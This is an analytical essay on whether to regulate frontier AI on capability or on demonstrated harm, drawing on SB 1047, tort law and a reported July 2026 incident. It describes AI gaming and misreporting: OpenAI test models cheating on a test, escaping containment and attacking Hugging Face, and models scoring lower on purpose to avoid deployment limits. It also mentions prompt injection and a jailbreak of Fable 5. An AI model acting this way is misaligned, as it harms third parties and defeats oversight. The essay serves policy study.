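# Regulating AI on possible capabilities or on demonstrated harm: evasion of control, liability, investigation and the location of research

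## What the dispute is about

Lawmakers, judges and legal scholars disagree about whether to regulate the most advanced AI models by capability or by demonstrated harm. Regulating by capability means placing legal duties on a company because of what its model could do, while regulating by demonstrated harm means acting only once a model has injured someone, cost them money or broken into their systems. They disagree most sharply over the danger that a model might escape the control of the people who run it.

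The dispute is about whether a government may order more tests, forbid the release or fine the company when a company's own tests suggest that its new model might be able to evade human control, but the model has hurt nobody. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls the United States' advance rules for such models "anemic", and most of the regulating is still left to courts that hear cases after the damage. The question became less hypothetical in July 2026, when two OpenAI models under test got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

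The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators need something they can measure, so several statutes define these models by the computation used in training. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers test frontier models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside it. They also use the models inside the company, often before any public release, which is called internal deployment. Both practices matter here because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), published two years before the July attack, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as part of a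 test, the worm escapes through a flaw in the containment, and it spreads to millions of machines.

### Capability, propensity, incident and harm

People on all sides of the debate confuse four things that call for different evidence. A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, whether or not it has ever done it outside a test. A propensity is how readily the model does it in practice. An incident without injury is a case in which a model acted outside its limits but nobody was harmed, perhaps because an engineer noticed in time. A demonstrated harm is an injury, loss or unauthorised intrusion that has occurred and can be traced to an AI system.

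AI systems can fairly be compared to locksmiths. Nearly all locksmiths could burgle a house, but very few are inclined to. If a locksmith tries a neighbour's lock at night and then walks away, that is an incident, and if he steals something, that is a harm. Some American states nevertheless license locksmiths because of what they can do.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows the gap between capability and propensity. Researchers trained an AI agent (a program that acts on its own towards a goal) to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could get around the level, but it had learned to head for a location instead of the coin, and a test of its navigation skills would not have revealed that.

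Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a serious loss of control. A model must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud servers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to consider propensities and "affordances", roughly what a model's surroundings allow it to do, as well as capabilities.

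A law that acts on capability alone therefore addresses only one of the three conditions. Its defenders can reply, probably correctly, that capability is the easiest of the three to test in advance. But a low score on a capability test can reflect a propensity to underperform as well as a lack of skill. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment.

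Policymakers and courts can use the words "incident" and "harm" more narrowly than the public does. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event that involves actual harm and an AI hazard as one that was only potentially harmful. Under these definitions, a model that leaves its sandbox but affects nothing outside it is a hazard, though most newspapers would call it an incident. Courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). A firm that loses a week's sales after an intrusion has been harmed in the ordinary sense but may still struggle to recover the money.

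### Evasion of control, misuse and malfunction

Evasion of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer or user set, in ways they did not direct and may not see. It is less serious than loss of control, and an engineer might end it in minutes. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They found that experts disagreed widely about such scenarios, with some calling them implausible and others taking human extinction seriously as an outcome. In work published in February 2026, before the July attack, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

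A model could evade control without anyone programming it to, because developers cannot fully predict what behaviour their training will produce and sometimes reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

Misuse is different because a person supplies the bad purpose. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a released model to build a worm that he could not have built without it. They contrast this with a case in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. An ordinary malfunction involves no breach of limits. An agent that books a flight for Wednesday when its owner asked for Tuesday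 has made a mistake while using only the access its owner gave it.

The categories overlap. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page so that an agent that reads it acts against its user's wishes. This is misuse by the attacker, but to the user it looks as if the agent has stopped following orders. The distinction still matters in law. Misuse leaves a culprit who can be sued or prosecuted, and a plain malfunction is much like other product failures. After an evasion, only the developer and the user are left to hold responsible, and both may be able to say truthfully that they did not ask for what the agent did.

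### Rules before harm and liability after it

An ex ante rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs. For example, a city that requires building permits checks the plans before construction starts, and it can fine an owner who builds without a permit even if the house is safe. Ex post liability applies after harm has occurred. If the house collapses and the neighbours sue, a court decides whether the builder must pay. For AI, the equivalent of the permit is a required test, report or licence.

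As in the permit example, a government can punish a company whose model has hurt nobody, but ordinarily only for breaking a rule that a legislature or an agency has already made. Without such a rule, the main body of law left is tort law, the largely judge-made state law about harms people do to one another.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff an injury the law recognises.

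Foreseeability limits that responsibility, since a defendant is typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "somewhat nebulous and pliable", because judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable when they think it unfair to make the defendant pay.

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, gives the example of dynamite blasting, where debris may land somewhere unexpected no matter how careful the crew is.

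Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages from its commercial seller without proving that the seller was careless. How far it applies to AI is unsettled. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, few courts had ruled on whether software is a product, and the usual answer seemed to be that it was not unless it came inside a physical object.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. The doctrine is centuries old. Kendrick, in the *Yale Law Journal*, counts more than three thousand recent opioid lawsuits based on it.

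An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can sometimes grant one before harm occurs. Private individuals can seek one against a public nuisance if they have standing to sue on behalf of others, according to Baker McKenzie's *The US plaintiffs class action bar increasingly looks to and relies upon* (2020).

Most of this law does not apply to the company in the opening example. A claim for damages requires an injury, and the company has caused none. Only an injunction could in principle be used against the company without a new statute, and a judge would first have to accept that the danger was real enough.

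### Who pays, who may investigate and where research is done

The victim of a harm that nobody was sure would happen may end up bearing its cost. In a negligence suit, the developer can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and this argument is strongest against the first victim of a new kind of failure. The law professor Ryan Calo made this point in The Straits Times about the July attack, saying that proving someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Under strict liability, the victim would not have to argue about foreseeability, but still could not collect more from the company than it has. Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, could guarantee victims a minimum payment. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) discusses this idea.

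Investigators usually need an event before they can use their powers. Police can investigate after a death, and an injured person can sue and demand documents. When harm is only possible, the company that built the model keeps control of it and its logs. Even after an intrusion, outsiders may not know there is anything to investigate. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* reports that when models from the developer Anthropic broke into the systems of three organisations during testing, two of the three learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to find those risks.

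Companies can also move their research. A legislature that imposes costs because of a danger that may never arise could lose laboratories to a place without such rules, and a model trained there could still attack computers in the jurisdiction the laboratory left. That jurisdiction would have lost jobs without preventing any harm if the danger is not real, and if it is real, the legislature would also have lost oversight of the research.

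### Present harms, future harms and the question of timing

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) think one version of this dispute is a mistake. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, they argued that concerns about present harms, such as discriminatory hiring software, and concerns about future catastrophes mostly support the same rules. Their best example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. This can catch toxic outputs and also show how a model behaves in novel situations and how much dangerous information it contains. They also argued that a statute passed for today's harms gives lawmakers something to amend when new threats arrive, and that fear of catastrophe can win political support from people who are not moved by concerns about privacy and discrimination.

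They are probably right about much of the regulatory machinery, but their argument concerns which harms to regulate. Whichever harms a legislature picks, it must still decide when to act. Government prescreening of models, one of the measures they mention, takes place before harm occurs, whether the screeners are looking for bias or for attempts to escape, so someone who wants proof of harm first will object to it either way.

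Agreeing on a test does not settle what should follow from a bad result. Regulators of hiring software can base a standard on documented cases, such as Amazon's hiring algorithm, which marked women down. There is much less evidence on which to base a standard for a model that might escape. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult even to say how likely a model would have to be to undermine human control before mandatory safeguards were warranted. They call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

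There are four competing views on how to handle that dilemma. Advocates of waiting want governments to act only after harm has occurred. Their most direct opponents would impose duties on a developer as soon as tests show that its model could do grave damage. Others would first require developers to disclose what they know, then tighten the rules when a trigger fixed in advance is met. The fourth group would set no rules in advance and instead make developers pay for whatever harm their models cause.

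## The case for waiting until harm is demonstrated

Most people who want to wait do not claim that AI is harmless. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at more than 80%. He has objected to the timing of the laws. He made the case in the summer of 2024 in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, while California was considering SB 1047, a bill on frontier models.

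The bill would not have applied to any model then available to the public, and most of its supporters agreed with Ball that those models posed no such threat. He therefore described legislators as "stabbing in the dark" at dangers that later models might pose. If they waited until the danger was clearer, they could write a law to fit it. He expected clear evidence to prompt action by the federal government too, which he thought better suited to the job than California. He also did not want to set a precedent of regulating new technologies on speculation.

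Ball wanted someone to demonstrate the potential for catastrophe, which a test could do without anyone getting hurt, so his standard is less strict than waiting for an actual injury. He also accepts early action when the problem is well defined. For example, he approves of governments adopting new encryption standards before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the old ones, because mathematicians already knew what such a machine would break.

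### Why early rules might miss

The European Union's AI Act is probably the best example of a law that had trouble keeping up with the technology. Leicht's *A Moving Target* recounts that the Act's drafters began by regulating deployed systems, then made late additions of computation thresholds and pre-release duties after general-purpose models became dominant. Developers then found that they could get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A threshold that counts only training computation misses this, so the EU had to adjust again through its code of practice. Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have had the same problem.

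Thresholds can also cover far more models than legislators intended. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first used that figure in 2023, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado concludes that Congress should order a definition based on capabilities and keep updating it. That seems fair, since the need to fix a bad threshold doesn't show that legislators should wait.

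Ball's doubts extend beyond thresholds. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills while it works. He did not want lawmakers to assume how developers would achieve it. Developers might let the model process much more text at once, which would require little change to the rules. Or they might let it keep altering its own parameters, in which case regulators could learn little from a test before release about what the model could do a month later.

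Ball thinks legislators can't easily correct such mistakes, because "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices constrain later ones. Part of his worry is that teachers, actors and therapists whose jobs AI threatens will look for any government power they can use against it, and might find a convenient one in an office set up to prevent catastrophes.

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the law professor Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that alarm about rogue machines was pushing Congress towards the wrong rule, a requirement that companies be able to shut their models down. She thought the attack mainly showed that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its own containment. She cited website cookie notices as an example of a measure that survives although people know it achieves little.

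Some evidence contradicts the claim that AI laws are hard to change. New York amended its frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, before it took effect, and aligned its definitions with California's. But Ball was mostly worried about agencies, and abolishing an agency is much harder than amending a definition.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Many people who would wait to regulate AI models would still regulate how people use them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, also opposed SB 1047. The reasoning is that the developer of a general-purpose model can't know what its customers will do, since the model that helps a nurse write a letter can also help a fraudster write a thousand. Fraud and breaking into computers are crimes whatever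 tools the criminal uses, so on this view existing law already covers most harmful uses and legislators only have to fill the gaps. Maldonado lists state rules in Colorado, Illinois and California that apply to how people use a system, not how developers build it.

Regulating applications of AI works well for biased hiring software and most misuse. It works poorly for evasion of control, because nobody has put the model to a harmful use. According to OpenAI, the models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test the company had given them, and no customer was involved. A law on applications would therefore not have covered the attack.

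It also does little about a catastrophe that a user causes on purpose, since punishing the culprit afterwards is little comfort. Ball himself mocked this idea: "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them". He thinks AI companies are responsible for reducing some of these well-known risks.

### California's SB 1047

Californians argued over this question in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not have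 released it if the risk was unreasonable.

Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. It also covered damage on that scale by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Those incidents included cases in which a model raised the risk of critical harm by doing something no user had requested. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 attack under that clause.

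A developer could therefore have broken this law without hurting anyone, and much of that summer's argument was about what should happen to a developer that did. The June version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed, would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk. A new Frontier Model Division would have supervised the developers. The attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The committee's analysts called the requirements "not onerous", since developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, and other opponents warned that companies would leave California.

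The most detailed objection came from Anthropic, which believed the danger was real. In a letter of 23 July, the company objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue for large penalties for breaching a safety standard even if no harm had occurred (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry that knows which precautions work, but that AI developers were still finding out. As an example, it said its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and discovered many ambiguities as soon as they applied it to a product.

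Anthropic proposed that the state require each developer to publish a protocol but let the developer decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. A company that thought the danger imaginary could skip the precautions, but it would risk that liability. The position is still demanding, because Anthropic also argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models. It said a laptop maker has no such duty because a laptop can't be trained to refuse.

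Wiener accepted many of these changes in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups sponsoring the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", as in negligence law, and removed the Frontier Model Division.

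But the attorney general could still ask for an injunction. The final text allows the large penalties only for death, injury, damage to property, theft or an imminent threat, but sets no such condition on injunctions. Calvin answered that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) still called this power "a vector for overreach". But it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Several Democrats in Congress were less satisfied, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that "substantial problems" remained. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

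Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He rejected its way of picking out dangerous models, but not the idea of acting before harm occurs. Newsom (2024) wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings, which is the argument for regulating uses. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. He warned that smaller models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. If that is right, it supports a broader law.

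The bill's supporters disputed that the danger was speculative. Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that these were harms "that people are trying to perpetrate today". Calvin, in a statement that Wiener's office released, called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

Newsom then convened a group of experts that included Li, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The next year California passed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Ball supported it too. He had changed his mind partly because of o1-preview, which OpenAI released about a month after the August amendments. The model was trained to reason at length before answering, and it convinced him that capabilities would rise quickly. He still thought the veto had done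 little harm, because no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented.

### When waiting pays

The dispute can be written as a comparison of costs. Let C be the yearly cost of a rule, p the chance in any year of a disaster while legislators wait, L the loss from that disaster, and r the share of the risk that the rule would remove. Waiting is the better choice if

C > p × L × r

The right-hand side is the loss the rule would prevent in an average year. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $1 billion a year, a disaster would cost $500 billion, and the rule would halve the risk. If the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%, the rule prevents an average loss of 0.001 × $500 billion × 0.5, or $0.25 billion a year, and legislators should wait. If the chance is 1%, the rule prevents $2.5 billion a year and they should act. The break-even point is 0.4%, or one disaster every 250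 years.

Two people could agree about everything else and still disagree about regulation because one thinks the annual chance of a disaster is 0.1% and the other thinks it is 1%. Experience will not settle this any time soon. A decade without a disaster would happen about 90% of the time if the chance were 1% a year, and about 99% of the time if it were 0.1%. Such a decade is very weak evidence for either number, and it would take about 300 years without a disaster to rule out a 1% chance with the usual 95% confidence. The chance also changes with every new generation of models. Ball was right that no catastrophe followed the veto, but that is almost no evidence about whether the veto was wise.

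That leaves tests, near misses and the divided opinion of experts as ways to estimate p.

The other quantities are also in dispute, and many of the arguments for waiting are about r, the share of the risk that a rule removes. If a rule targeted the wrong danger and removed only a tenth of the risk, it would prevent an expected $0.5 billion in harm a year at a 1% chance, and waiting would again be the better choice.

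C depends heavily on the kind of rule. Anthropic thought that companies like itself could manage the burden of the amended SB 1047. A rule that delayed releases could cost much more. Ball, in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), pointed out that developers have only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay is expensive.

The size of L matters even more. If L is $500 million, the lowest figure for a critical harm in SB 1047, a rule that cost $1 billion a year would cost more than it saved, even if the disaster were certain to happen every year without it. The case for acting early therefore has to rest on much larger disasters. But if L includes human extinction, the right-hand side becomes so large that almost any chance of it justifies almost any rule. I suspect few legislators would accept a method that leads to that conclusion.

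The inequality also treats each year separately, which assumes that legislators can drop or improve a rule at any time. Suppose instead that a rule passed today removes a tenth of the risk and can never be improved, while a rule passed after a year of study would remove half. At a 1% chance, waiting gives up $0.5 billion of protection in the first year and gains $2 billion of extra protection in every later year. Path dependency can therefore justify a short wait even when the danger is high, but this advantage disappears if legislators can amend the rule easily.

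### Whether a warning would come first

The case for waiting assumes that people can learn from the first disaster and legislate afterwards. Opponents reply that the first disaster might be too large to give legislators another chance, for example if a model escaped, copied itself widely and resisted removal.

Ball answered in Hyperdimensional that most risks would give smaller warnings first. He argued that anyone who disagrees has to believe that models will leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic, that the dangerous model will be uncontrolled (because someone released it openly, its developer controlled it badly or a malicious group built it), and that governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months. He thought this combination very unlikely and noted that the federal government had quickly taken control of daily life in the pandemic.

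The three things are less likely to happen together than any one of them is alone, but they are connected, because a faster leap leaves a developer less time to improve its controls and a government less time to react. Ball himself found the leap the most believable of the three, because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. Leicht, who shares many of his doubts about early rules, worries that a fairly minor gain in ability could push a model over a dangerous threshold before the gain's effects show up anywhere.

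The July 2026 attack was a partial test of Ball's argument. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, described it as a warning. That seems right, because the intrusion was real but nowhere near a catastrophe. Advocates of waiting can fairly say they predicted this, but one warning does not show that every danger will come with one.

The attack did more to undermine Ball's case for trusting developers. He had reasoned that companies that keep their models private can monitor how customers use them and cut off abuse. But the July attack happened during a test, with no customer involved. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test, according to Klonick, and the models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions before anyone noticed.

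He was right that governments would not be indifferent. The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. In June, before the attack, the Trump administration had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. But these measures were hardly the careful, evidence-based lawmaking that waiting was supposed to produce. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that when the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model, it had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete thresholds. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Frightened officials will act whether or not a legislature has given them rules, so any comparison of waiting with regulating early should count the harm from improvised measures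 against waiting.

Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team on frontier AI policy, about two weeks before the company disclosed the attack. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he promised that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter. He had moved away from simply waiting before he joined, when he supported SB 53, and he still opposes more ambitious steps. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Ball was "fairly confident" that the executive order on AI that Trump signed in June 2026 was a mistake.

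Klonick shares his fear of bad rules that last, but she does not want Congress to wait. She wants it to require incident reports, independent audits of containment and security standards for internal testing, and to impose liability for harm to third parties. She points out that a legislator could vote for all of these without believing any model is about to go rogue, as long as they believe AI companies cut corners like other firms.

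## The case for acting on capabilities before harm

Advocates of early action would regulate a model based on what tests show it could do. They worry most about irreversible harm. Damages can make up for a wrecked car but not for a pandemic, because they cannot compensate the people who died and no company could afford to compensate everyone else.

Developers can also take irreversible steps long before any harm occurs. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) once it has published them. Bengio and colleagues add that publishing the weights makes it easier for other people to remove the safeguards. A government therefore has its best chance to intervene before the weights are published, and it loses that chance if it waits for the model to cause harm.

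Laws also take a long time to pass. California legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, but the state had no frontier-model law in force until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably do coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At that pace, the length of those tasks would grow almost ninefold in the nearly two years California took. New capabilities also sometimes emerge unpredictably, so legislators cannot count on two years' notice.

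Most of the people at risk from AI never agreed to that risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. A worm that shut down hospitals would hurt them as much as it hurt the developer's customers. On its own, this argument would also rule out airliners, since people who live under a flight path never agreed to the risk of a crash. It is stronger if the worst case is far larger than a plane crash and the benefits go mostly to other people.

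In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the law professor Noam Kolt argued that AI companies have little incentive to prevent harms spread across a whole society, because they do not pay for them. A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences that few people anticipate. Kolt also argued that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mostly dealt with immediate risks. The harms that concerned him included slow damage, such as when automated systems manipulate public information and weaken political institutions. Waiting for demonstrated harm is especially unsuitable for this kind of damage, because there may never be a single victim who can prove a claim.

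### The precautionary principle

People often call this reasoning the precautionary principle, but they use the name for two very different rules. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Governments must therefore still consider whether a measure is worth its cost.

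The strong form of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that whoever proposes an activity should bear that burden, not the public. A legislature following the weak form could require containment tests before anyone had shown that a model would escape, while one following the strong form would keep every model off the market until its developer proved that it could not escape, which no developer can do.

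Cass Sunstein, a law professor, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids everything, because precautions carry risks too. If a government blocks a model that is good at finding software flaws, hospitals go on running flawed software, so the principle also forbids blocking the model. In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues tried to rescue the strong form by limiting it to ruin, meaning harm that is global and irreversible. They thought it should apply to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because they considered the damage from a reactor accident more limited.

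Most serious advocates of frontier-model laws defend something close to the weak form. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing limits on what developers do. The main exception concerns superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is the strong form, applied only to a technology that nobody had yet built.

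### Why a lack of evidence can be a reason to act

Casper and colleagues were answering politicians, investors and academics who had called for "evidence-based" AI policy, including Newsom in his veto of SB 1047. They don't object to using evidence, but they argue that if lawmakers refuse to act without strong evidence, and companies hold most of it, companies can delay regulation by withholding it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

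Researchers also neglect risks that are hard to measure. They can easily train a model not to make hateful statements about an ethnic group, but it may still describe that group in subtly worse terms. Standard tests don't always help. One review that Casper and colleagues cite found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

Evidence is hardest to find for disasters that have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-four chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about 7.5% of the time.

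Casper and colleagues also think the research community is biased towards good news about AI. Large technology companies have funded or employed most academic computer scientists at some point, and a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that the papers emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethics. Casper and colleagues do not discuss the possibility of a bias towards bad news. A researcher whose grant comes from a foundation worried about extinction has some reason to look for alarming behaviour, and a developer may enjoy advertising a model as dangerously powerful.

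Some advocates of acting before harm compare calls for more evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. A doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain for drastic measures. S. J. Green, who had run research at British American Tobacco, later admitted that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

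These cases show that an industry with money at stake can use scientific caution as a delaying tactic, but not that AI is dangerous. By 1965 legislators were ignoring strong evidence against cigarettes, which the US Surgeon General had reported the year before. For a model that might escape, though, much of the evidence does not exist yet. Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the people who raised the alarm were right, and a fair comparison would include false alarms.

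The proposed solution depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance may be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the labels sooner, because labels reduce ignorance. Likewise, a crude computation threshold can do damage if it triggers a ban, but if it only triggers registration, the worst result is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

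Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals, all of them process rules. Developers would register frontier models with the government, including models they use only internally, and describe each model's scale and intended uses. They would report on their own risk assessments, have an independent assessor do another, and document their security, their computing resources and what happens after release. Regulators would receive the full documents, and the public would receive redacted versions. Other goals include a government institute to study risks, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents. By Casper and colleagues' count, in February 2025 the EU had fully met nine of the goals and the United States had fully met only one, the government institute.

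Some of these requirements are less demanding than they sound. A developer would have to document whether it had any procedure for shutting down its models, but a company without one could comply by saying so. Developers would still face pressure because courts could later compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. At present, lawyers commonly advise engineers not to mention dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer may read those emails to a jury.

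A critic like Ball might object that registration leads to licensing. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. That is a good answer to companies that would rather not disclose, but it does less to address Ball's fear that people with other grievances would take over the agency.

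Disclosure does not settle what to do when the documents describe something frightening. The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues identify, whether to act on limited evidence or wait for more, is most acute here. They found robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They recommend no particular policy. Advocates of early action argue that acting too early is the less serious mistake, because a legislature can repeal a useless rule but cannot undo a pandemic.

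Several developers reasoned similarly in 2025, adding safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They did this although nobody had been hurt and there was no proof that the models would make a difference. Bengio told Transformer, for its article *Yoshua Bengio*, that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", citing signs of deception among the new evidence.

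### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models in June 2026 are an example of a government acting on what a model might enable. The Trump administration had taken office promising to get out of the AI industry's way, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order asking agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that it also called for a benchmark of dangerous capabilities, which a licensing scheme would need.

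A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also gave a small group of organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

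Officials feared that people who got around Fable 5's safeguards could use the model to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, and write working attacks. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, they were worried about military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. Their concern was misuse rather than a model escaping control, but it was still about what a model might enable. The concern had some basis, since Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It was unclear whether Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from the public.

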